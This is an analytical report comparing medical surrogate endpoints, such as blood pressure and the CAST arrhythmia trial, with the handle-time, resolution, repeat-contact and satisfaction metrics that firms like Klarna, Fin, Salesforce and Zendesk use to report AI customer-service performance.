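# Surrogate endpoints and the trustworthiness of performance claims for deployed AI agents

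## What firms report about AI assistants, and what a surrogate endpoint is

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when that outcome is slow, costly or hard to observe. The term comes from medicine, where a trial may record blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Companies that use AI assistants in customer service make a similar substitution. They report how long contacts last, how many end without a human agent, how often customers come back and how customers rate the exchange, and offer these numbers as evidence that the assistant helps people. How well these numbers support that conclusion depends on how the firm defines each measure and how closely the measure tracks what customers need.

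On 27 February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, published results for the first month of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The company has since issued other figures and gone back to recruiting human agents. The February release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, contains four kinds of figures.

| Kind | Klarna's figures for the first month |
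|---|---|
| Volume | 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats |
| Cost | The work of 700 full-time agents; an estimated $40 million improvement in profit in 2024 |
| Speed | Customers "resolve their errands" in under 2 minutes, against 11 minutes before |
| Quality | Customer satisfaction on par with human agents; a 25% drop in repeat inquiries |

The volume figures count every conversation, whether or not it helped the customer. The cost figures concern Klarna's spending, and an outsider cannot reconstruct them from the rest of the release. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations come to about 3,300 each in the month. At 11 minutes per conversation, that is about 600 hours of work per person, nearly four times a normal working month. Klarna presumably assumed that agents handle several chats at once, or included waiting time in the 11 minutes,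 but the release does not explain the calculation.

The speed figure has a different problem, which is that two sources describe it differently. Klarna described it as the time customers take to resolve their errands, while *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, a Fortune article (Hogg, 2024), reported the same number as the length of an average conversation. A chat about a refund can end in two minutes even if the money arrives nine days later or never arrives.

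On quality, Klarna described the assistant as "more accurate in errand resolution" and said this led to a drop in repeat inquiries. It published no measurement of accuracy, so the reader has to infer the accuracy from the drop. Hogg's article repeated the inference, attributing the drop to fewer chatbot errors but qualifying this with "apparently". The chatbot may well have made fewer errors, but customers also stop writing when they give up or telephone instead. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story on the supplier's website, lists the same results in the same wording.

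None of the figures directly measures whether customers' problems were solved correctly. Klarna is not unusual in this, and companies still report results this way. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (October 2026) headlines a fall in case handling time. L’Oréal's advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. It is plausible that this saves advisers time, but the time saved doesn't show how much customers benefit.

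### User benefit and the firm's benefit

These measures stand in for user benefit, which means that the user's problem is solved correctly, with acceptable time and effort, and without later harm. For example, a customer may return a pair of shoes and still receive an invoice for them. The correct solution is to cancel the invoice. Acceptable effort might mean sending one message without having to find the parcel receipt. Later harm would be a reminder fee or a debt collector's letter because the assistant paused the invoice instead of cancelling it.

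Each part leaves traces that a firm could look for. The best evidence of correctness is often the later state of the order or account, such as whether the balance is zero after thirty days. Many of the tasks that Klarna listed for its assistant (refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes, wrong invoices) end in an entry in a company's own books, so this kind of check wouldn't require contacting the customer again. Where the user wanted information and no entry exists, experts can read the conversation and judge the answer.

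The account record doesn't show customer effort, so a firm has to ask a random sample of customers about it some days later. People who volunteer a rating at the end of a chat may differ from those who close the window, and neither group knows yet whether the refund will come.

Two signs of harm are upheld complaints and customers leaving. An upheld complaint is one that the firm or an outside body investigated and decided in the customer's favour. Both measures are imprecise, because many people who suffer a loss never complain, and some customers leave for reasons unrelated to service. A firm would want to use several such measures together, since one can make up for another's weaknesses.

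A correct answer can also disappoint the customer. If the customer never returned the shoes, the assistant is right to say that the invoice stands, but may get a poor rating for it. A false assurance that pleases the customer is worse, because it raises both the satisfaction score and the eventual harm.

The firm's benefits are different from the customer's and include lower costs, higher revenue and a better position with investors. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, presented the two as moving together, with "superior experiences for our customers at better prices" alongside better returns for investors. They often do, since a short chat that settles the matter saves the firm money and the customer time, and satisfied customers tend to stay. But a firm also saves money, at least for a while, when it wrongly refuses a refund. Hogg's article cites reports that Klarna was in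 talks with banks at the time about a stock market listing at a valuation of $20 billion, which gave it particular reason to care about investors.

Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, describe an experiment in which Microsoft's search engine Bing added extra links to its advertisements. Revenue rose, but the measures of user experience got worse and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the ads took up more of the screen. Bing then showed fewer ads per search to offset the extra space. With that adjustment, the change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year and had a neutral effect on users. If the team had looked only at revenue, it would have considered the first version a success and shipped it.

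### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In medicine, the true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself. The 2016 *Glossary* by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health describes it as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a substitute for measuring that outcome directly. Based on earlier evidence, researchers expect it to predict the benefit.

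Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. People don't feel a systolic pressure of 160 (the higher of the two numbers in a reading, in millimetres of mercury, or mm Hg), but they want to lower it because high pressure leads to strokes. Trials have confirmed that drugs that lower blood pressure prevent some strokes. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled the records of 344,716 people from 48 randomised trials and found that reducing systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%.

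Researchers would rather not wait for strokes because they are rare. In the same data, only 4.0% of participants had one over a median of about four years. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) includes a British trial from 1985 that followed 17,354 people with mildly raised blood pressure for about five years. There were only 169 strokes, 60 in the treated group and 109 in the untreated group.

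Every participant, however, has a blood pressure, and the treated group's fell by about 10 mm Hg more than the other group's. Readings in the pooled trials varied between people with a standard deviation of about 20 mm Hg. If researchers planning a new trial expected similar results and wanted an 80% chance of detecting them at the conventional 5% significance level, a textbook calculation gives roughly 60 people per group to detect the difference in pressure, and roughly 4,700 per group, followed for five years, to detect the difference in strokes. Measuring pressure is also quick. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that measured blood pressure two months after treatment began, as a substitute for stroke, heart disease and death.

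Savings on this scale explain why surrogates are so common. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials, depending on the field and the definition, have a surrogate as their main outcome. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guidance page from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports that 45% of the new drugs the agency approved from 2010 to 2012 were approved on the basis of a surrogate. It adds that surrogates are sometimes used because a trial that waited for the clinical outcome would be unethical.

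Customer service has the same incentives on a smaller scale. A firm can see the handle time of every chat as soon as it closes, at no cost. It may take weeks to learn that a dispute was settled badly, and serious errors can be so rare that counting them takes many hours of expert review. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that T-Tech deployed to answer questions about referral bonuses. Reviewers read 722 segments of its conversations and found critical errors in about five (0.7%). With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%.

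### Treatment effects and A/B tests

Drug trials and software tests both aim to estimate a treatment effect, which is the average change in an outcome that an intervention causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this difference for a single customer, because someone who took an invoice to the AI assistant did not also take it to a human agent. The experimenter therefore has to compare similar groups.

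Groups of users that form on their own are rarely comparable. Kohavi and Longbotham report that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who saw more error messages and suffered more crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users, who tend to stay, also run into more errors simply by using the software more, not because crashes make people loyal.

Klarna's comparisons are open to the same doubt. Its customers could still choose a live agent, and those with the most complicated disputes may well have done so, leaving the assistant with the quick cases. The 11 minutes came from an earlier period, when the mix of questions, the season or the app itself may have differed. The assistant may still have made service faster. A fall from 11 minutes to under 2 is large, and differences between customers might account for only a small part of it, but the release doesn't give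 enough information to tell how much.

Randomisation deals with the problem by assigning each user to a group with the equivalent of a coin toss. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything, including things that nobody recorded, such as users' patience or the difficulty of their questions. Any gap in results larger than chance would produce must come from the intervention. An A/B test is a randomised experiment on live users. Group A, the control, keeps the existing version while group B gets the new one over the same period, and returning users stay in the same group. The estimated treatment effect is the average outcome in group B minus the average outcome in group A.

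T-Tech ran such a test for eight days, splitting its traffic at random between its new agent and its existing scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The old bot closed 63.3% of its conversations without a human operator and the new agent closed 80.8%, a treatment effect of 17.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 16.4 to 18.8 points.

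Randomisation makes it credible that the new agent caused the extra closures, but it does not show that a closed conversation is a solved problem. Stoianov and colleagues make the same distinction, so they also tracked repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and had experts look for mistakes. The experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions and in 25.9% of the old bot's. This review is a much closer measure of user benefit than the closure rate, although it did not follow customers to see whether their bonuses were paid.

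### Three questions about a proxy

In this report, "proxy" means a company metric that stands in for user benefit, as distinct from a surrogate endpoint in medicine. How much trust a claim based on a proxy deserves depends on the answers to three separate questions.

Readers need to know how a proxy is defined to judge whether it was counted honestly. In the FDA-NIH glossary, an endpoint is a precisely defined variable, and a proper definition covers what the researchers assess, when, with what tools, and how they combine several readings from one person. Klarna reports a 25% drop in repeat inquiries without any of these details. It does not say whether a second message had to concern the same problem, how many days it waited for one, or whether a phone call would have counted. T-Tech at least gives a 48-hour window for its figure.

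For a proxy to be a valid surrogate, a change in it must predict a change in benefit. Customers with short chats may tend to be the ones with solved problems, but the same working group warns in *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) that a correlation across individuals is necessary but not sufficient. Medicine has had surrogates that improved under treatment while more patients died. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate for stroke through many trials that measured both. Even with such evidence, FDA guidance cautions that a surrogate that worked in one setting has sometimes misled in another. For an AI assistant, a new type of customer problem or a new way of ending chats could be such a change of setting.

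A proxy is weaker evidence if the firm chose it after seeing the results. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend that companies compute hundreds of metrics in an experiment to catch surprises, but base the decision on one overall criterion that the organisation has agreed on. A firm writing a press release doesn't have to commit to one metric in this way. If it tracks repeat contact over two, seven and thirty days, by chat and by phone, it has six results to choose from. If it publishes one because it is the best of the six, that figure will overstate the assistant's performance, even if the firm counted all six correctly and each is a fair guide to user benefit.

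## How handle time, resolution, repeat contact and satisfaction are counted

Customer service software logs the time of every message, who wrote last, whether the conversation went to a human agent and any rating the customer left. Companies compute handle time, resolution, repeat contact and satisfaction from these records. The log rarely shows whether the customer still has the problem, so each measure needs a rule for turning records into a result, and vendors have chosen different rules.

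### Handle time

Average handle time is the total length of all contacts in a period divided by the number of contacts. The start of a contact is easy to log, but companies have some choice in what counts as the end. If a customer reads an answer and leaves without closing the chat, it stays open until the software closes it. In Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, that takes two hours by default, according to the company's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*. A company that measures chats up to the last message will report much shorter times than one that measures up to the timeout.

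Handle time can also miss a real benefit. If the clock starts only when an agent picks up, the measure leaves out the 15 minutes a customer saves by getting an immediate reply instead of waiting in a queue.

A more serious error arises when a company compares its AI assistant's chats with everything its human agents used to handle. Suppose that two-thirds of chats are easy and take a human agent 6 minutes, while the other third are hard and take 21. The company then gives the easy chats to an assistant that finishes them in 2 minutes. (These figures are invented.)

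| Chats | Share | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2/3 | 6 (human) | 2 (AI) |
| Hard | 1/3 | 21 (human) | 21 (human) |
| All | 1 | 11 | 8.3 |

The average time across all chats is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 21 = 11 minutes before and ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 21 = 8.3 minutes after. The company can truthfully report a fall from 6 to 2 minutes on easy chats, or from 11 to 8.3 overall. Reporting "11 to 2" compares all chats before with only the easy ones after, which makes a 24% reduction look like 82%. With this comparison, even an assistant no faster than the human agents would seem to cut the time from 11 minutes to 6. Klarna's comparison of 11 minutes with under 2 may contain this error, since its assistant took only two-thirds of the chats.

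The same shift makes the human agents look worse. Their average rises from 11 minutes to 21 because they now see only hard cases, though nobody is working more slowly.

Handle time also covers only one contact, but a customer may need several to solve a problem. If a quarter of the easy chats fail and those customers then spend 6 minutes with a human agent, the assistant's average is still 2 minutes, but customers spend an average of 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5 minutes per problem. Handoffs cause a similar problem. An assistant might spend 3 minutes on each hard case before passing it on, bringing the customer's total to 24 minutes. If the company starts a new clock at the handoff, those 3 minutes count as a short chat in the assistant's average.

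Customers who give up also lower the average handle time, because a chat they abandon after one useless reply is very short. That average also leaves out people who never found a way to make contact.

### Resolution and self-service

The resolution rate is the number of contacts a company counts as resolved divided by the number it considers relevant. The hardest decision is how to count customers who stop writing. Many people don't bother to confirm that an answer worked, so counting only confirmed successes would understate the assistant's performance. But counting every silent customer as resolved would include people who gave up.

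Large vendors publish their rules for what counts as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the rules for Fin, an AI agent made by the company of the same name, formerly Intercom. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition for Salesforce's Help Agent, which Martin obtained from a Salesforce product executive. Microsoft defines resolution for agents that companies build with its Copilot Studio, and Zendesk defined it for the payment plan it introduced in 2024.

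| Vendor | When a silent customer counts as resolved |
|---|---|
| Fin | The agent's last message was an answer, and the customer left without asking for more help |
| Salesforce Help Agent | The conversation had at least two turns, with no negative feedback and no request for a human, and then timed out (two hours for messaging, ten minutes for voice) |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The agent asked "Did that answer your question?" and the customer didn't reply |
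| Zendesk (2024 rule) | The customer was inactive for 72 hours, and an AI check found the bot's response relevant |

All four vendors count a customer's silence as success under some conditions, but their safeguards differ. Fin doesn't count a resolution if its agent's last message was a clarifying question. However, Sher confirms that a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer counts as an "assumed resolution", unless the agent detected the frustration and handed the conversation over. Fin's rule for customers who ask for a person is harder to defend. A company can set the agent to collect details from these customers, and if one goes quiet without giving them, Fin still counts the conversation as resolved.

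When Salesforce launched its Help Agent in June 2026, it promised not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Martin asked whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor would count as a resolution. The company replied that it has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Under its formal rule, an unhappy customer who leaves without saying so does count as a resolution. Salesforce's own analytics dashboard classifies sessions that time out as "abandoned", so the same session could be recorded as abandoned but billed as resolved.

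In April 2026, Zendesk criticised other vendors for counting chats that time out as resolved. In one of its examples, a customer reports a double charge, receives the reply "Let me look into that" and steps away. Zendesk uses an AI model to assess from the whole conversation whether the agent solved the problem, which should catch such cases. This is a better safeguard than a timer, but it relies only on what the conversation contains. If the agent wrote that it had cancelled the charge but the cancellation failed in the billing system, the transcript would look like a success.

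It is hard to tell from public evidence how often a customer's silence hides a failure. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Fin's customer forum, a user reports checking a month of conversations by hand. Fin's agent had taken part in 40 and marked 16 (40%) as resolved. The user judged that it had not solved 9 of those 16, which leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. Because the sample is so small, the share of marked resolutions that were false could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters, and people with bad results are more likely to post. The figure can't be reliably applied to Fin's customers in general, but any company could repeat the check on a larger random sample.

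The self-service rate, a looser measure, is the share of contacts that end without the user asking for a human or being passed to one. Vendors often call a similar measure "deflection", and Microsoft notes that each organisation defines it differently. Zendesk counts any conversation that doesn't end in escalation, including those that end with the bot's default reply. In Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, deflection includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting negatively to one. Under these definitions, an assistant that helped no one and offered no way to reach a person could still deflect nearly everyone.

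Zendesk has a stricter alternative, "AI agent-handled". It requires a meaningful request, a last message that the agent understood, and no attempt to escalate, even a failed one. This excludes some of the worst cases, such as a customer who asks for a human when none is available.

On Salesforce's own help site, even a resolved request often seems not to replace a case for human staff. Tableau, Salesforce's data analysis subsidiary, reports that Agentforce handled over 1 million requests there and resolved nearly 80% of them, while the number of support cases fell by 5%. If all of the roughly 800,000 resolved requests would otherwise have become cases, a 5% fall would mean that Salesforce normally receives about 16 million cases in the same period. More likely, many of these users would have searched the help articles instead. The assistant may have saved them time, but the resolution rate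 is a poor measure of how much work it took off human agents.

### Which contacts go in the denominator

Companies can also raise a resolution rate without resolving more conversations. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, illustrates a change Fin made in June 2026 with an example of 1,000 conversations. The agent was active in 750, had an opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250. Fin used to divide 250 by 750 and report 33%, but now divides by 500 and reports 50%. The resolved conversations are still 25% of the total, which Fin reports separately as the automation rate.

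A good reason for the new method is that an agent can't resolve a conversation its owner has told it to pass on at once. But the excluded group also contains customers who ask for a human before they ask a question. Suppose the agent annoys people so much that 100 of the 250 customers it used to fail now ask for a human straight away. They drop out of the denominator, and the resolution rate rises from 50% to 250 ÷ 400 = 62.5%. The automation rate stays at 25%, so a reader with both figures can see that the agent isn't resolving any more conversations than before.

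The resolution rate also depends on the mix of questions. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns buyers that resolving 85% of password resets is a different problem from resolving 65% of all queries. A company could raise its rate by restricting the agent to password resets, without helping customers who have other problems.

An experiment at Airbnb illustrates how much the unit of counting matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe a test of a new support assistant, with 1,328 users randomly assigned to the old version and 1,346 to the new one. They classified each of the assistant's responses:

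| Measure | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that sent the user to a human on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Responses that offered to connect the user to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handoffs to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% |

A company could describe the first row as a 45% fall in escalations, although handoffs fell by only 4%. The two figures can differ because the first row is a share of responses, not of people. An assistant that sends twenty messages before one handoff has half the escalation rate of one that sends ten, even though the same number of people reach a human. The first row also excludes cases in which an automatic safety rule transferred the user.

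Zhao and colleagues take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new assistant wasn't keeping people from human help. That is reasonable, but the test was so small that, if the handoff rate is a share of users, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. In a larger comparison with about 139,000 sessions on each side, the company's "self-solve" rate rose by 1.77 points among English-language sessions. The new assistant probably helped somewhat more users manage without a human, but the gain is far smaller than the fall in escalation responses would imply.

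### Payment per resolution

The definition of a resolution now also determines what companies pay. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, and Salesforce charges $2 for its Help Agent. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, as Dina reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (2026), so one company now owns both sets of rules.

Payment per resolution gives the vendor a better incentive than a fee per message. The vendor earns nothing if its agent passes everyone to a human, so it has a reason to make the agent more capable. But the vendor earns its fee from the logged event, whether or not the agent solved the problem. If a customer is about to give up and leaves after the next reply, Fin earns 99 cents if its agent gave a generic answer but nothing if it asked a clarifying question, which gives Fin a reason to have the agent guess.

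Fin doesn't necessarily tune its agent to guess, and some of its rules discourage this. Buyers can open each conversation that Fin charged for, and Fin removes the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. It also waives the fee whenever its agent detects frustration and escalates. However, the refund rule covers only the same conversation, so a customer who starts a new chat or telephones instead wouldn't trigger it.

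The company that buys the service has mixed incentives to count resolutions accurately. It pays less when fewer conversations count as resolved, so it has a reason to challenge doubtful ones. But Microsoft puts the typical cost of phone support from a human representative at $5 to $10. At 99 cents per resolution, even a false one saves the buyer money as long as the customer doesn't contact support again. The customer bears most of the harm from a false resolution but isn't a party to the contract.

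Disputes between buyer and vendor may not reveal such cases. Salesforce told Martin that it would settle disputes by giving the buyer session counts and full transcripts to verify that it had applied the rules correctly. A buyer could use these to confirm that a customer was silent for two hours, but would still not know why the customer stopped replying.

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), an analysis of AI pricing, lists "gaming pressure on the detection rule," drifting definitions and disputes over who deserves credit among the risks of charging for outcomes. It recommends that vendors number each version of a definition and attach the version number and evidence the customer can see to every charge. A buyer could then tell whether a higher resolution rate came from a better agent or a new definition.

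Descriptions of these schemes also tend to omit that a customer's silence can trigger the fee. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, published a customer story, *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, in which the fee applies "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked. Under Fin's current published rules, the fee also applies when the customer leaves without replying.

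Zendesk bills customers on a different count of resolutions from the one it displays. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a "contained" resolution as a meaningful request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also has signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions until May 2026 and has counted both kinds since then. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise, but it bills only for verified resolutions. For example, if a company had 1,000 conversations, of which 300 were verified and 200 contained, its rate would rise from 30% to 50% and its bill would stay the same.

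The billed number is probably the better guide to how much users benefit, because it requires more evidence and someone with money at stake has a reason to check it. A company that advertises its assistant has more reason to quote the higher number.

### Repeat contact

A repeat contact is a further contact by the same user about the same issue within a set number of days. Counting repeat contacts can catch some failures that a resolution rate misses. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked Fin for such a measure on behalf of a company that uses its agent. Osmundsen argued that a customer's silence doesn't reliably indicate success, and that even customers who confirm a fix may discover later that it didn't work. Fin marked the request as released in June 2026.

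Repeat contact has a blind spot of its own, which a simple formula makes clear. Assume for the moment that users whose problems are solved never write again. Then

repeat rate = share of users left unresolved × chance that an unresolved user returns by a counted channel.

The company observes only the product of the two terms. With invented figures again, suppose that a new assistant solves fewer problems and also makes it less likely that dissatisfied users come back:

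| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users left unresolved | 20% | 24% |
| Chance that they return by a counted channel | 80% | 50% |
| Repeat rate | 16% | 12% |
| Users left unresolved who don't return | 4% | 12% |

The repeat rate falls by 25%, the same drop Klarna reported, while unresolved problems rise by 20%. The number of people whose problem is unresolved and who don't come back triples.

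The share of users with unresolved problems is the repeat rate divided by the chance that such a user returns. If the repeat rate is 12% and that chance is still 80%, only 15% of users have unresolved problems and the assistant has improved the service. If the chance has fallen to 60%, the share is 20%, the same as before. If it has fallen below 60%, the service has become worse. A 25% fall in repeats therefore means the service has improved only if users with unresolved problems are still more than three-quarters as likely to return as before, which can't be determined from the repeat rate alone.

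Customers can become less likely to return for many reasons unrelated to better answers. The company may hide the chat button or close a phone line. After two circular conversations with an assistant, customers may not try a third, and some will phone, write to a regulator or switch to another company. If the company counts only repeat chats, it can't distinguish a customer who switched to the phone from one whose problem was solved.

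The repeat rate also depends on the time window. Fin offers windows of 24, 48 and 72 hours. One of Zendesk's examples of a bad answer is "Refunds are processed in 5-7 business days". A customer who receives it has no reason to write again within 72 hours, even if nobody ever issued the refund, so all three windows would miss the failure. An assistant that quotes longer waiting times would even lower its repeat rate, because customers would complain after the window ends.

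A longer window counts more of these failures but also more contacts about other matters. Fin matches contacts by customer, not by issue, so a customer who asks about a refund on Monday and a password on Tuesday counts as a repeat. Suppose that 5% of users with solved problems write again about something else within the window. In the example above, the repeat rate would then be 0.80 × 5% + 16% = 20% before the change and 0.76 × 5% + 12% = 15.8% after it. These unrelated contacts make the repeat rate a weaker measure of unsolved problems. They can also raise it for harmless reasons, since people may bring more questions to an assistant that is pleasant to use.

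Matching by issue avoids this, but a person or model must decide whether two messages concern the same problem. A strict matcher will miss customers who describe the problem differently the second time, so the company can lower its repeat rate by making the matcher stricter.

Another difficulty is that Fin divides by all conversations in the period, not just those its agent resolved. If the agent resolved 400 of 1,000 conversations, and 60 of those customers started a new conversation within 24 hours, Fin's recontact rate would be 6%. The share of resolved conversations that led to another contact would be 15% (60 ÷ 400). A surge of unrelated new questions would lower Fin's rate even if customers whose conversations were resolved came back just as often.

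### Satisfaction

Companies usually ask customers for a rating right after the contact. The most common measure based on these ratings is customer satisfaction (CSAT), but companies calculate it differently. Fin reports the percentage of ratings in the top two of five categories, while Microsoft reports the average score. If two of five customers give the top rating and the other three give the middle one, Fin's method gives 40% and Microsoft's gives a better-sounding 3.8 out of 5.

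Transactional net promoter score (tNPS) is based on asking customers how likely they are to recommend the service, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 6 or lower are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. A score of 30 can mean 30% promoters and no detractors, or 60% promoters and 30% detractors, a difference that matters to a company concerned about harm.

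Satisfaction scores count only the customers who respond, whichever formula is used. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and that 20% of the satisfied and 10% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The company receives 140 good ratings and 30 bad ones, so it reports 82% satisfaction when the true figure is 70%. If dissatisfied customers later start closing the window sooner and only 5% of them leave a rating, the reported figure rises to 90% even though customers are no more satisfied. The bias can also lower the score, since some people leave a rating only when they are angry. Publishing the response rate at least lets readers judge how large the bias could be.

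Even if every customer answers, a satisfaction survey can come too early to measure whether the problem was solved. Salesforce asks for the score on its help site at the end of the interaction, and tNPS surveys go out at the same point. A customer who asked about opening hours can judge the answer by then, but one who is still waiting for a refund can rate only the tone of the conversation and how believable the promise was. A later survey would avoid this but would probably get fewer replies.

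A company can also raise its scores by changing who talks to the assistant. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe agents at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. They note that tNPS usually trades off against the self-service rate. A company can raise its overall tNPS by passing hard cases or frustrated users directly to humans, but this lowers the self-service rate.

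Part of such a gain may be real. Suppose an assistant handles 80 easy cases with a tNPS of 60 and 20 hard ones with a tNPS of −20, for a combined score of 44. The company then sends the hard cases to human agents, who achieve a tNPS of 10 on them. The score across all 100 customers rises from 44 to 50 because the people with hard cases get better help. The assistant's own score rises from 44 to 60, although it serves the easy cases as before. Gupta and colleagues measure tNPS separately for AI and human agents, so a reader also needs the self-service rate to distinguish better service from a change in who the assistant serves. Both measures rose in four of Nubank's five A/B tests, which could not have happened only because more cases were handed to humans.

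## Why a measure that goes with benefit can mislead about a treatment

Suppose an A/B test shows that a new assistant raised the share of chats that close without a human, and that in past chats that closed this way, users usually had their problems solved. The new assistant may still solve no more problems than before, or even fewer, because it may close more chats in ways that don't help users or that harm them. Cardiologists had the same problem in a late-1980s trial that became the standard warning about surrogate endpoints.

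### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, before the next normal beat is due. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for later cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. Suppressing the beats made sense because many of these patients die suddenly when the ventricles fall into a chaotic rhythm, which an extra beat seemed to trigger. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well, but, as Wiki Journal Club notes, the earlier studies were too small to settle whether patients on the drugs lived longer.

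The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Veeva's trial registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes the design. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether one of them suppressed the extra heartbeats. Only patients who responded went on to the main stage, where researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. This design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

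In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim results and found 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, against 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues' final count, after an average follow-up of ten months, was similar:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
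| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference of 4.8 percentage points is about one additional death for every 21 people treated. Chance alone is a poor explanation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.5 to 7.2 points. Most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

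Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in milder events (fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias, new heart attacks or the need for a pacemaker). A trial that had tracked all of these alongside the extra beats, but hadn't counted deaths, would still have made the drugs look safe. Similarly, a company may not be able to make up for one weak proxy by adding several more, because the additional proxies can all miss the same harm.

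### How a surrogate and an outcome come apart

A surrogate is most reliable when the disease does its damage through the surrogate and the treatment works only by changing it. HIV comes close to meeting both conditions. The virus destroys immune cells until the patient develops AIDS, and antiretroviral drugs help by stopping the virus from multiplying. Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022), in *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*, list the amount of HIV in the blood among the surrogates that regulators have accepted when approving drugs. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, says that a surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and capture all of the treatment's effects on it.

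Correlation can satisfy only the first requirement. In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained how surrogates fail with a set of causal diagrams, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints.

Some surrogates are by-products of a disease and don't contribute to its harm. Prostate tumours release the protein prostate-specific antigen (PSA) into the blood, so PSA levels tend to rise as a tumour grows, but the protein itself does not kill patients. In customer service, a "thank you" at the end of a chat is a by-product of a solved problem. If a firm has its assistant end chats with a warm message that invites a polite reply, it will receive more thanks without solving more problems.

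A treatment can also change the measurement directly. Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, roughly halves a man's PSA level whether or not he has cancer, so doctors who screen men on the drug usually double the reading. Similarly, a firm can lower its average handle time by cutting the inactivity timeout from two hours to ten minutes, without changing any of its agent's answers.

In other cases the surrogate does affect the outcome, but so do other causes that the treatment doesn't change. High blood pressure causes strokes, and so do clots that form in the heart during atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. A patient with both conditions can bring their blood pressure down to normal and still have much of the stroke risk. Similarly, a firm might find from its records that it solves problems 20 percentage points more often when replies are quick, partly because its well-staffed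 teams both reply quickly and process refunds on time. An assistant that only speeds up replies will raise the share of problems solved by less than 20 points.

A surrogate is most dangerous when the treatment also causes harm that the surrogate doesn't capture. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial. European authorities later withdrew it because of its risks to the heart. Similarly, an assistant might solve password problems in a minute by relaxing the identity check. Every proxy in the chat log would improve, but the firm would be exposing its customers to fraud.

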